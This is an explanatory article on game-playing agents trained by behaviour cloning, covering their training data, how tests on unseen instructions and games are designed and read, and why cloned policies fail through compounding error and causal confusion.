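# How game agents trained by imitation cope with unseen instructions and unseen games, and how this is measured

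## How a game agent is trained by imitation and then tested

A game agent is a computer program that plays a video game. Many recent agents use the same interface as a human player. They take the screen image as input and output key presses, mouse movements or gamepad inputs, with no access to the game's internal data. One common way to build such an agent is behaviour cloning, a kind of supervised learning. Engineers train a neural network on recordings of play to predict what the player did at each moment, given what was on the screen and, in many cases, a written instruction such as "collect wood".

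Since 2024 several companies have used imitation, alone or with other training, to build single agents that play many games. Google DeepMind has SIMA and SIMA 2, ByteDance has Game-TARS, NVIDIA has NitroGen, Player2 has Open-P2P and Roblox has SCRIPT2PLAY. Much of the interest in these agents is in how they handle instructions that no demonstrator received and games that no demonstrator played. Interpreting the results of such tests requires some knowledge of the training, because two agents can reach the same score in quite different ways.

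### From the screen to the keys

The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions. It is a function, $\pi(a \mid o, g)$, that assigns a probability to each possible action $a$ given an observation $o$ (often just the current frame) and an instruction $g$, if there is one. The game draws a frame, the policy turns the frame into an action, the computer passes that action to the game as keyboard or gamepad input, and the game draws the next frame. Each action therefore helps determine the policy's next input.

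In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) run this loop every 200 milliseconds. Their agent, SCRIPT2PLAY, receives one frame and the instruction, then writes a short line of text that gives a mouse displacement and the keys to hold during each of the next four 50-millisecond intervals. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) use a gamepad instead. Their policy receives a single frame of 256 by 256 pixels and outputs the next 16 actions at once, each with 16 on/off buttons and four numbers for the joysticks. Neither policy has any record of earlier frames, whereas Open-P2P uses a history of 200 frames, according to *Cortex* (2026), a paper on a compact Quake-playing agent.

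### The cloning objective

Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. In the notation above, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid o, g)\right],$$

where $a$ is the demonstrator's action and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all recorded moments.

In one example frame, there is a gap in a bridge just ahead, the instruction is "go to the red marker", and for simplicity the policy has only three keys to choose from. The policy gives W (walk forward) a probability of 0.7, A (step left) 0.2 and Space (jump) 0.1. The demonstrator pressed Space, so the loss for this frame is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$. If the demonstrator had pressed W, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$.

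Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss. If the network computes its probabilities with a softmax (it exponentiates a raw score for each key and rescales the results to sum to one), the slope of the loss with respect to each score is that key's predicted probability, with one subtracted only for the key the demonstrator pressed. Here the slopes are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. Subtracting them directly from the scores, a step of size 1, changes the probabilities to about 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32 and lowers the loss to 1.12. In a real network, the step changes weights that all frames share, so an improvement on one frame can help or hurt predictions on others.

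Suppose the recordings contain this same frame ten times, and the players pressed Space in six cases and W in four. The best possible prediction is 0.6 for Space and 0.4 for W, so training cannot bring the average loss below about 0.67. The players who pressed W may have wanted a longer run-up, or they may have fallen. The loss is the same in either case, because the objective has no term for what happened after the key press.

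Developers adjust the formula. Liu and colleagues multiply the loss by five when the set of held keys changes. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, reports that more than 90% of recorded steps repeat the previous action, and it halves a step's weight with each further repetition (1, ½, ¼ and so on). NitroGen drops the log-probability. Instead, Magne and colleagues mix random noise into the recorded actions and train the network, with a squared-error loss, to predict the direction from the noise back to the player's action, a technique called flow matching. This is still cloning, because the player's action remains the target.

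### Where the demonstrations come from

The most direct source of training data is paid players. For the first SIMA agent, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues collected play in more than ten 3D environments in two main ways (*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, 2024). Some participants played freely, and annotators added instructions to the recordings afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person telling the other what to do. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team explains in *SIMA 2* (2025) that an instruction written in hindsight describes what the player did but did not cause it, whereas in the paired setup the instruction always comes first. The paired recordings are therefore closer to what the agent is supposed to do, which is act on instructions.

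For Game-TARS, annotators voiced their reasoning while they played, at three or more key moments a minute. Speech recognition and a language model turned the audio into short written thoughts, which the agent has to produce along with its actions. The team also had to correct the timing of the recorded inputs, because the recorder logged each one slightly late, after the frame in which the player acted. Without this correction, the network would learn to infer an action from its visible effect, which has not happened yet when the agent has to choose an action during play.

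Public video is far more plentiful, but most of it lacks any record of the player's inputs. Magne and colleagues therefore gathered 71,000 hours of videos whose creators display a live picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen. They located the gamepad by matching it against about 300 templates, and trained a second network to read the buttons and sticks. On recordings with known inputs, this network got the buttons right in 96% of frames and reached an R² of 0.84 on joystick position. After discarding stretches in which the player did little, they kept 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They masked the on-screen gamepad so that the policy could not copy the inputs from it.

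When a video shows no gamepad, an inverse-dynamics model can guess each input from the frames before and after it, which is easier than choosing the action in advance. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, trained one on paid annotators' play and used it to label public videos for Pixels2Play, the predecessor of Open-P2P. For Open-P2P, *Cortex* reports a corpus of more than 8,300 hours of recorded human inputs. It includes trajectories in which humans correct the play, which make up under 1% of the annotated data.

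SCRIPT2PLAY uses no human play. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) builds a small game and writes a scripted teacher for it. The teacher is a program that reads the exact positions and speeds of everything in the game and plays through ordinary keyboard and mouse inputs. Liu and colleagues keep only the teacher's successful runs. The policy trains on the frames, the instructions and the teacher's actions, but is never given the exact positions that the teacher reads. Their 150.3 hours of data consist of 123.4 hours from 41 generated Roblox games and 26.9 hours from Minecraft.

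### Cloning and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy plays the game, a reward function scores the result, and training raises the probability of actions that led to high scores. On the bridge above, a policy that gives Space a probability of 0.1 will jump about one time in ten. If the jump earns a reward and the fall earns nothing, reinforcement learning, unlike cloning, makes jumping more likely even if no demonstrator ever jumped there. But if the policy never jumps, there is no reward to learn from, which is one reason to start with cloning and add reinforcement learning later.

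Reinforcement learning requires access to the games. Yue and colleagues point out that somebody has to instrument each game to extract a reward, so most agents trained this way play only one game. Abi Raad and colleagues add that every copy of a commercial game needs its own graphics processor, which rules out the hundreds or thousands of parallel copies common in reinforcement learning research.

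SIMA 2 nevertheless combines imitation with reinforcement learning. After supervised training, the SIMA Team trained it further on tasks that each consist of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checks the outcome. This stage used only the training games, not those reserved for testing. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also describes an agent with about 2,400 hours of gameplay pretraining and about 1,000 hours of annotated play in *Honkai: Star Rail*, followed by reinforcement learning on rewards that the environment verifies.

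Game-TARS belongs with the cloned agents, because its published training recipe describes no reward from the agent's own play. It is harder to classify than the others because Liu and colleagues list its training data as "Human play + RL gym" and its developers call one stage "reinforcement fine-tuning". In that stage, the team ran the model over recorded play, with no game running, and marked the steps where it failed to predict the human's action. At those steps the model generated a written thought and then an action, and the team kept the thought for further training only if the action matched the human's. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) also groups Game-TARS with SIMA and NitroGen, apart from agents with online reinforcement learning.

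| Agent | Data and hours | Takes instructions? | Purely cloned? | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Paid players in more than ten 3D environments | Yes | Yes | Abi Raad and colleagues |
| Game-TARS (ByteDance, 2025) | Human play, much of it with spoken thoughts; about 20,000 h, then about 2,000 h | Yes | Yes | *Game-TARS* |
| SIMA 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Mostly paid players, plus examples with reasoning written by Gemini | Yes | No, reinforcement learning follows | *SIMA 2* |
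| NitroGen (NVIDIA, 2026) | Videos with an on-screen gamepad; 40,000 h | No | Yes | Magne and colleagues |
| Open-P2P (Player2, 2026) | Recorded human inputs; more than 8,300 h | A stated goal for its predecessor | Yes | *Cortex* |
| SCRIPT2PLAY (Roblox, 2026) | Scripted teachers; 150.3 h | Yes | Yes | Liu and colleagues |

"Purely cloned" here means that the agent learned to act in games only by imitation, though most of these agents start from networks already trained on images or text. The hours of data are only a rough guide to scale, because free play includes wandering that verified teacher runs do not.

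The second-to-last column matters when someone credits a result to cloning. If SIMA 2 succeeds in a game outside its training set, the ability could come from the human recordings, from the reinforcement learning or from Gemini, the pretrained model underneath. Keeping the test games out of the reinforcement learning stage makes the test fair, but it does not show which source was responsible, because skills from that stage can transfer too. *Player-1* (2026), by researchers in Singapore and at Tencent, offers direct evidence of such transfer. The team fine-tuned models on 6,044 recorded trajectories, then trained them further with reinforcement learning in sixteen synthetic games. The models improved on their supervised starting point, and the gains extended beyond those sixteen games. To credit cloning in such a case, one would want the same model's score on the same tasks before reinforcement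 learning began.

Liu and colleagues report a higher average than Game-TARS on a set of Minecraft tasks, but their table wrongly labels Game-TARS as trained by cloning plus reinforcement learning. Readers who trust the label will conclude that cloning alone did better than cloning plus reinforcement learning. Both agents were trained only by cloning, and they differ in their data and underlying models.

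### Task, run and success rate

A task is a start state and a goal, usually given as an instruction. For commercial games, Abi Raad and colleagues pair a saved game with a sentence. Liu and colleagues write a task as $(s_0, g, V)$, where $s_0$ is the initial scene, $g$ is the instruction, and $V$ is a verifier that checks whether the attempt succeeded.

Laser Maintenance Bridge, one of the games generated to produce training data, also has every part that a test needs. The player stands in first-person view on a narrow bridge above a drop, facing a sweeping laser, a gap, a first marker, a low laser and a second marker. One task is to reach the first marker. A paired task uses the identical scene, but the goal is the second marker, which also requires crouching under the low laser. To succeed, the player must reach the right marker within 14 seconds, stand still on it for 0.3 seconds and then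 go another 0.8 seconds without a violation. Falling, touching a laser and going too far all count as violations.

A run, also called an episode, rollout or trial, is one attempt at one task, from the start state to success, failure or the time limit. The success rate is the number of successful runs divided by the total number of runs. In a check with added input delay, the scripted teacher for this game succeeded in 119 of 120 runs (99.2%) and failed once, through contact with a laser. A policy that ignored the instruction and always stopped perfectly at the first marker would score 100% on one task and 0% on its twin. The average of 50% would misleadingly suggest middling skill at both.

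Published success rates are nearly always averages of this sort, over several tasks and several runs of each. Magne and colleagues test NitroGen on three tasks per game with five runs per task, or 15 runs per game. The SIMA Team uses 50 Minecraft tasks with 15 starting configurations each, or 750 runs if each configuration is run once. The result can also depend on how the average weights the tasks. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues test on 49 tasks that involve exploring and handling objects, 74 menu tasks and 13 combat tasks. They average the results within each group, then take the unweighted mean of the three group averages. A single combat task therefore counts almost six times as much as a single menu task.

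## What counts as an unseen instruction or an unseen game

The training distribution is the mix of screens, instructions and actions from which an agent's training examples came. A test case is out of distribution if the training distribution would produce it rarely or never. This is a more useful definition of "unseen" than "not identical to any training frame", which would cover almost every screen in a test. NitroGen's input, for example, is a colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels, which consists of 196,608 numbers, and a slight turn of the camera changes most of them.

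Nobody can calculate that probability for a real agent. Developers instead hold something out of training, such as a set of saved positions, a list of tasks or a whole game, and test on that. But a held-out case can still be very close to the training data. Some games that are in the training data can also be far from most of it. In the 40,000 hours of play that Magne and colleagues used for NitroGen, 15 games have more than 1,000 hours each, while more than 150 have an hour or less. A test in a game with an hour or less would not count as a test on an unseen game, even though screens from that game are very rare in the training data.

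### New screens, new instructions and new pairs

Either the screen or the instruction can be new. An agent trained to follow "go to the campfire" in one game may receive the same instruction in another game, or a new instruction in a game it was trained on. The screen and the instruction may also each be familiar but never have appeared together in training.

New pairs of familiar instructions and settings are easy to overlook. Suppose the training data has a desert arena and a snow arena, each with red and blue targets, and the instruction was always "shoot all red targets" in the desert and "shoot all blue targets" in the snow. A policy that uses the ground and ignores the instruction can then predict the demonstrators' actions as well as one that uses the instruction, so both have the same training loss. The difference appears only when the pairing changes. If the instruction in the desert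 is "shoot all blue targets", the policy that ignores it will shoot the red ones.

Liu and colleagues guard against this with paired tasks like the two on the laser bridge. Both instructions in a pair occur with the same scene during training, so the agent can't predict the teacher's actions from the scene alone. Liu and colleagues also discard a game if its verifier accepts the wrong target.

### Degrees of novelty

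The table below uses an imaginary agent that learned from keyboard-and-mouse recordings of Minecraft and a few other survival games. Its training instructions include "collect wood", "follow the cow" and "attack the pig".

| What is new | Example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | "Collect wood" from a saved position that no demonstration used | Map, rules, menus, instruction |
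| Wording | "Fetch some timber" | The task and the scene |
| Task in a known game | "Shear a sheep", which no demonstrator did | The game and its controls |
| Combination of known words | "Follow the pig" | Every word, and both animals |
| Level | "Collect wood" in a newly generated world | Rules, materials, instruction |
| Game | "Collect wood" in a survival game absent from training | The kind of task, and probably many keys |
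| Engine or genre | "Overtake the red car" in a racing game | Some words, perhaps some keys |
| Controls | "Collect wood" in Minecraft with a gamepad | Everything on the screen |

The rows overlap. "Follow the pig" is also a new task, and a new game always has new levels and start states. But the instructions in a new game can be familiar, so a test in an unseen game can leave the agent's handling of language almost untested.

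The order roughly follows how much of the game changes, not how hard the task is. A known game can become very hard if the agent starts from a saved position at the bottom of a dark cave. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* makes a similar point about maps, modes and games. A new mode (a variant of the rules within one title) can change the rules a great deal, while two separate titles may share their controls and objectives. Earlier experiments with Atari game modes found that a policy can fail even when the change looks small.

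SIMA 2's ordinary tests belong in the first row. They all start from saved states that are not in the training data, but *SIMA 2* notes that maps, menus and items stay largely the same. Such a test can detect a policy that has memorised a sequence of key presses from one starting point, but it cannot show whether the agent would cope with a menu it has never opened.

A test of new wording compares phrasings the policy trained on with ones it has not seen. Each instruction on SCRIPT2PLAY's laser bridge has two paraphrases, which add variety to the training data. Testing new wording there would require another paraphrase that is not used in training.

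In a separate experiment with 565 Minecraft tasks, Liu and colleagues tested new tasks in a known game. They trained on 429 tasks and held out 136 from across all the task types: 30% of the mining and combat tasks, 20% of the crafting tasks, and five each from interaction and smelting. Killing a zombie was always held out, so the policy had no demonstrations of that task, though it could learn from tasks with many other creatures. The team tested both the held-out tasks and 240 of the training tasks in worlds absent from the training data, so the new worlds don't explain a drop in performance from the training tasks to the held-out ones. Such a drop reflects either the new tasks or a difference in difficulty between the two groups.

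### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers worked on these distinctions before the current game agents existed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes each level or task by a context, which can be a random seed, an ID number or a list of settings. The context stays fixed throughout a run and determines where the run starts, how the world looks and responds to actions, and what earns a reward. Researchers choose one set of contexts for training and another for testing.

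In this vocabulary, a new start state or level is state variation, new graphics are observation variation, and new physics is dynamics variation. A new task is reward variation, because the agent has to achieve something different. The instruction is the part of the context that the policy observes. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments suitable for studying generalization. The state varied in 42 of them and the reward in only 20, and no environment varied the reward alone. The older benchmarks thus offered little opportunity to study a new goal in an otherwise unchanged world, which is what a new instruction creates.

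The survey also separates unseen cases from out-of-distribution cases. Its standard example is Procgen, a set of simple games in which a program builds each level from a random seed (procedural generation). The usual protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on everything the generator can produce. Most test levels are new, but they come from the same generator as the training levels. Kirk and colleagues call this the independent and identically distributed (IID) setting. It tests whether the policy learned more than those 200 layouts, which a policy can easily fail to do, but not how the policy copes with a different kind of level.

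In their main evaluation of NitroGen, Magne and colleagues did not hold any games out of the training data. Some of the test games have fixed layouts, which may have partly appeared in that data. Others generate new levels each time, so memorising a layout does not help. Success on generated levels is therefore evidence about new levels, not new games, although the team calls it zero-shot generalisation.

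Where researchers can control the settings, the survey by Kirk and colleagues distinguishes interpolation from extrapolation. In SCRIPT2PLAY's laser bridge, for example, gaps range from 2.4 to 3.0 units and sweeping lasers move at 5 to 8 units per second. A gap of 2.7 with a laser speed of 6 would be interpolation. A gap of 4 would be extrapolation, but still a fair test, since a running jump covers 5 units. If wide gaps had appeared only with slow lasers during training, a wide gap with a fast laser would be what the survey calls combinatorial interpolation, because the agent would have seen each value but not the two together.

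The new pairs and new combinations of words described above both recombine known parts. For language, Kirk and colleagues borrow the term systematicity for this, and substitutivity for coping with synonyms. The term productivity covers cases longer than any in training, such as a five-step instruction for an agent that has only seen two-step ones.

A common measure in this literature is the generalisation gap,

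$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R_{\text{train}}(\pi) - R_{\text{test}}(\pi),$$

where $R$ is the policy's average reward on the training or test contexts. With success rates of 70% on training games and 40% on a new game, the gap would be 30 percentage points. But the tasks in the new game might simply be harder, in which case part of the gap has nothing to do with novelty. A small gap can mislead as well: a policy that presses random keys will probably do equally badly everywhere and have a gap near zero. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap alongside test performance, not in place of it.

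New controls only partly fit this scheme, which assumes a fixed set of possible actions. If the same key opens a door in one game and drops an item in another, the set is the same and the difference can count as dynamics variation. Replacing a gamepad with a keyboard changes the set. NitroGen is a gamepad policy, so it cannot press a letter key unless someone adds a translation layer or changes the network. Without such a change, its failure in a keyboard-only game would be weak evidence about whether it could play the game with suitable controls.

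### Zero-shot tests and tests after fine-tuning

A zero-shot test measures whether the agent can play a new game or do a new task with no further training on it. If the agent first gets some training on the new game or task, called fine-tuning, the test instead measures whether its earlier training makes that game or task easier to learn.

Magne and colleagues claim in their abstract that NitroGen transfers effectively "to unseen games", but the supporting experiment uses fine-tuning. They pretrained NitroGen without one game, trained it further on recordings of that game (30 hours in one version), and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same amount of computation. The game was absent from pretraining but no longer unseen when the test began. This is a good way to measure the benefit of pretraining, but it does not show how well NitroGen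 plays a game it has no recordings of.

REGENT, another agent in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, falls between these cases. It looks up examples in demonstrations of the new game and combines them with a pretrained policy, without changing the policy's weights. REGENT is zero-shot if the term means only "no further training", but not under Kirk and colleagues' definition, which also rules out any data from the test cases. The stricter definition is more informative for game agents because demonstrations can show an agent a game's controls and winning moves even if its weights stay fixed.

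An agent's attempts in a new environment also stop being zero-shot once it has trained there on its own. SIMA 2, for example, can train itself in a new environment, with Gemini proposing tasks and scoring its attempts. Only its attempts before this training are zero-shot, even though the training uses no human demonstrations.

### Does success in a new game show generalisation?

Claims about unseen games often rest on an argument like this one:

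1. Training used no gameplay from game X.
2. So game X was new to the agent.
3. An agent can succeed in a game that is new to it only by generalising.
4. The agent succeeded in game X.
5. So the agent generalised.

The weakest inference is that a game is new to an agent because the agent was never trained on its gameplay, since agents can learn about games from other data. SIMA 2 had no Minecraft in its gameplay training, but it is built on Gemini, and the internet is full of Minecraft guides, pictures and discussions. Gemini had probably learned that logs come from trees well before it was trained to play games. This is contamination through pretraining, meaning that the base model has already been trained on material about the test. Minecraft is out of distribution for SIMA 2's gameplay data but not for its pretraining data, so anyone who calls a game out of distribution has to specify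 which data they mean.

The SIMA Team chose Minecraft to test how far SIMA 2 could rely on Gemini's prior understanding of the game's visuals and terms. A written guide contains recipes but not the mouse movements that carry them out. Success in Minecraft is therefore evidence that the agent can turn knowledge about a game into working keyboard and mouse actions, but only weak evidence that it could work out an unfamiliar game.

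The team chose ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, partly because it was new. ASKA entered early access in June 2024, and the team describes it as an entirely new setting for Gemini as well as for SIMA 2. Its recency makes prior exposure less likely, and far less has been written about it than about Minecraft. But *SIMA 2* appeared about eighteen months after ASKA, and if the base model's pretraining data extends past June 2024, it could include text about the game. Ruling this out would require knowing where the pretraining data ends, or asking the base model about ASKA before any gameplay training.

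An agent may also have been trained on images of a game without being trained to play it. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, the first SIMA agent's image encoders, the parts of the network that process the screen, had been fine-tuned on images from some of the games that were later held out, although the policy had never imitated play in them. The exception was Goat Simulator 3, which was left out of the visual fine-tuning too. Abi Raad and colleagues found that the agent still performed there about as well as one trained specifically for that game, so familiar images cannot fully explain its transfer.

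SpireBench, a benchmark based on the card game *Slay the Spire*, tests more directly for prior knowledge by consistently renaming every term in the game while leaving the rules unchanged. The renaming showed that the models' performance depended partly on prior knowledge of the game. An equivalent test for an agent that plays from the screen would probably have to replace the artwork as well as the words, which is difficult in a commercial game.

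A different problem is that an unseen game may closely resemble one the agent trained on. *ASKA* is a survival game about Vikings, and so is *Valheim*, one of SIMA 2's training games. The SIMA Team acknowledges that *ASKA* shares many high-level skills with the training games, including gathering resources, crafting, building and combat. Because the menus, visuals and mechanics differ, success in *ASKA* would still involve generalisation, but only to a closely related game.

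*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* separates three abilities that can transfer: recognising objects when their appearance changes, controlling the game when commands or timing change, and reasoning about new rules. A game can be new in one of these respects and familiar in the others. Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, created photorealistic scenes for testing SIMA 2, so the scenes cannot have been in SIMA 2's training data. But forests and city streets are ordinary subjects for a model pretrained on images. *The Gunk* is a linear story game, unlike the open-world games in SIMA 2's training set, but its opening mainly requires navigation and tool use, which SIMA 2 had practised.

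An unseen game must still have something in common with the training games for the test to be worth running. Kirk and colleagues point out that one can easily construct problems in which generalisation is impossible without strong prior knowledge of the new cases. If walking, doors and health bars all worked in unfamiliar ways, a zero-shot failure would not be surprising, and even a skilled human player would need time to experiment. A report should therefore state what overlapped with training and what was new, since calling a game "unseen" doesn't specify either.

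SCRIPT2PLAY raises a further difficulty, because knowledge of benchmarks can influence training data that contains no frames from the test games. Liu and colleagues used no gameplay from Unreal Engine 5 or Doom in post-training, the stage in which they turned a pretrained vision-language model into a game policy. But to decide which skills to train, they surveyed games on mainstream platforms and tasks in public benchmarks. They estimated how often each skill was needed and set its amount of training data accordingly. Combat and shooting received 56.4 of the 123.4 hours of Roblox play, and ball games received 1.3. Liu and colleagues do not specify which benchmarks they surveyed.

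The training games include "Line defense" and "Center defense", and two of the four test maps in ViZDoom, a research platform based on Doom, are "Defend Line" and "Defend Center". The similar names suggest that the policy had practised something like these tasks before it saw Doom, though they do not prove that the developers copied the maps, and defending a position is a common idea in games. Liu and colleagues also chose test games to match the setting of their training data. They used five of the twelve games in OmniGameArena, a benchmark built in Unreal Engine 5, and limited their choice to 3D games with instructions.

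This approach is legitimate, because a developer who wants a useful game agent should find out which skills games require, and the policy still had to cope with an engine whose graphics and physics were new to it. But the choice of skills matters a great deal. In the team's ablation, policies trained without the relevant category of data scored at or near the level of random play on all three Unreal games tested. The results therefore support the claim that skills practised in Roblox can carry over to another engine when the training covers what the test requires. They are much weaker evidence of how the policy would perform in a game whose demands nobody considered when choosing the training data. To test that, the developers would have to fix the training mix first and then let someone else choose the games.

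## Why a cloned policy fails away from its training data

A cloned policy can fail in a new game because the game requires a skill that nobody demonstrated. But cloning itself also causes policies to fail at tasks that their demonstrators performed many times. Researchers have mostly studied these failures in small, controlled settings, where they can change one thing at a time.

### Small errors that add up

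A cloned policy is trained only on screens that the demonstrators reached, but during play it can reach others. For example, if every demonstrator kept to the middle of a bridge and the policy drifts to the edge, it gets a view that was never in the training data and becomes more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a run lasts $T$ decisions, and each decision has a cost between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy and the demonstrator choose different actions, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, the argument goes roughly like this:

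1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability of a different action at step $t$ of the demonstrator's runs. The average of these is $\epsilon$, so they add up to $T\epsilon$.
2. Until its first deviation, the policy is still on the demonstrator's path. The probability that the first deviation comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$.
3. After that, training gives no guarantee about what the policy does. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds up to at most $T$.
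4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T$ times the sum of the $\epsilon_t$, or $T \times T\epsilon$.

With $J$ for the expected total cost of a run and $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's policy, the result is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

SCRIPT2PLAY makes a decision every 200 milliseconds, so the 14-second limit on its laser bridge allows 70 decisions. Suppose a policy has an independent 1% chance of deviating at each decision and never recovers. Its chance of making all 70 decisions without deviating is $0.99^{70}$, or 49%. The table compares this policy with one that recovers immediately.

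| Decisions in the run | Expected steps lost if it recovers at once | Expected steps lost if it never recovers | Bound, $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2 seconds) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 (4 seconds) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 70 (14 seconds) | 0.7 | 20 | 49 |
| 140 (28 seconds) | 1.4 | 65 | 196 |

If the policy never recovers from a mistake, doubling a short run from 10 to 20 decisions nearly quadruples the loss. At 140 decisions, the bound on the loss exceeds the length of the run, so it no longer rules out any possible loss.

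*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems that reach this worst case, where the extra cost grows with the square of $T$. In one of them, a program predicts a sequence, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. With $\epsilon$ at 1% and a sequence of 100 items, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if the program always receives the correct previous item.

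Game agents are usually scored by success rate. A run can fail only once, however many steps go wrong, so the same reasoning limits the drop in success rate to $T\epsilon$. In the 70-step example, this limit is 70 percentage points. If the demonstrator always succeeds and every deviation makes the run fail, the actual drop would be about 51 points.

The bound uses the true error rate on the demonstrator's states, which can be much higher than the error on the training examples if the policy has memorised them. It also treats every disagreement with the demonstrator as potentially disastrous, though a late turn in an open field usually does no harm. When six of ten players jump at a gap and four walk, even a policy that copies the group perfectly will often disagree with any one player.

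Later theory is more favourable to cloning. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues report in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) that Foster, Block and Misra (2024) derived a bound of roughly $R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ for the task the policy trained on. Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If the only reward is 1 for success, the bound does not depend on the length of the run. The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell take the error per step as given and work out how much it could reduce performance, while Foster, Block and Misra use the number of complete demonstrations to bound how often a run leaves the demonstrator's path at all.

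Neither bound covers a new game, because both start from the demonstrator's behaviour in the training tasks, so they can't be used to predict how much the error rate will rise. But even a small rise can have a large effect over many decisions. If a new game raises the error rate per step from 1% to 3%, the chance of making 70 decisions without a deviation falls from 49% to 12%.

### Demonstrations from the policy's own mistakes

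One remedy is to show the policy what to do after it has gone wrong. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), proposed by Ross and colleagues, does this in rounds. Developers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then plays, and the expert supplies the correct action for every state the policy reaches. The developers add these examples to the old ones, train a new policy on the whole collection, and repeat the process. At the end, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

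The guarantee changes because $\epsilon$ is now measured on states the policy itself reaches. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert took over immediately afterwards. The extra cost of a run is then at most $uT\epsilon$. If an expert can always undo a mistake at a cost of 3, the bound for the 70-decision run is 2.1, compared with 49 under the older bound. But if one wrong step means falling off the bridge, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

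DAgger needs many rounds (roughly in proportion to $uT$) and an expert who can label any state the policy reaches. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not normally have. If none of the available policies can imitate the expert well across all the collected states, $\epsilon$ stays high.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games. In *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, a linear controller steered the kart using a small image of the screen, and the kart could fall off the track. With ordinary cloning, extra laps from the human expert did not improve the controller, because nearly all of them looked alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off.

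In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned controller sometimes got stuck right against an obstacle because the demonstrations had no examples from that position. DAgger eventually added such positions to the training data, and Mario travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300. Both experiments trained the same kind of controller on different data, so they are good evidence that the choice of training states matters. However, the controllers were very simple, and the racing test used the same track for training and testing.

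Open-P2P uses a looser version of this idea. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) had a person watch the policy play and take over when it got stuck or behaved oddly. They trained only on the person's actions. This method covers only the failures that the person noticed, whereas DAgger would have labelled every state. The main experiments compare model sizes and amounts of data, so they don't show how much the corrections helped.

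A scripted teacher such as SCRIPT2PLAY's is a program, so it could easily answer DAgger's queries. Using DAgger in an unseen game, though, would require an expert for that game, and the test would no longer be zero-shot.

The policy's inputs can also differ from its training data before it makes any mistake. Yue and colleagues found that early versions of Open-P2P predicted recorded actions well but played poorly. One cause was video compression, which affected the training frames but not the frames during play. Another was that the training and playing programs shrank images with different functions, whose results looked identical to the eye. The team switched to a single function and added blur, noise and colour changes to the training images, which narrowed the gap. A new art style could plausibly degrade play too, since even a difference invisible to the eye did so in a familiar game.

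### Acting on the wrong cue

A policy can also predict the demonstrator's actions from something that does not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this problem with the example of a driving policy that can see the car's own brake light. The light is on in most frames where the driver is braking, so the policy may learn to brake when the light is on. It then predicts recorded driving well but does not brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

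For game agents, the easiest shortcut to learn is repeating the previous action. A policy that always did this would be right on more than 90% of the steps recorded for Game-TARS. It would be wrong only on the steps that matter, where the player started or stopped doing something. In actual play, if it started with no key pressed, it would stand still for the whole run.

Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). De Haan and colleagues' earlier remedy required some interaction with the environment, and they had tested it in simplified environments with the misleading cue added on purpose. Wen and colleagues knew in advance that the misleading cue was the previous action, so they could use a simpler method that works from recordings alone. Removing the history from the input, as NitroGen and SCRIPT2PLAY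 do, also prevents direct copying, but a single frame can still reveal the last action, as the brake light does.

A policy with causal confusion usually has a low loss on recordings but performs poorly once it is in control, according to *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023). Compounding error produces the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough to tell which problem is responsible.

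### Does scale solve causal confusion?

Open-P2P receives its previous actions as input because Yue and colleagues found that this makes its play more human-like. Without them, the policy acts continuously, whereas people hold a direction for a while or pause. The team argues that larger models and more data reduce the confusion caused by including previous actions.

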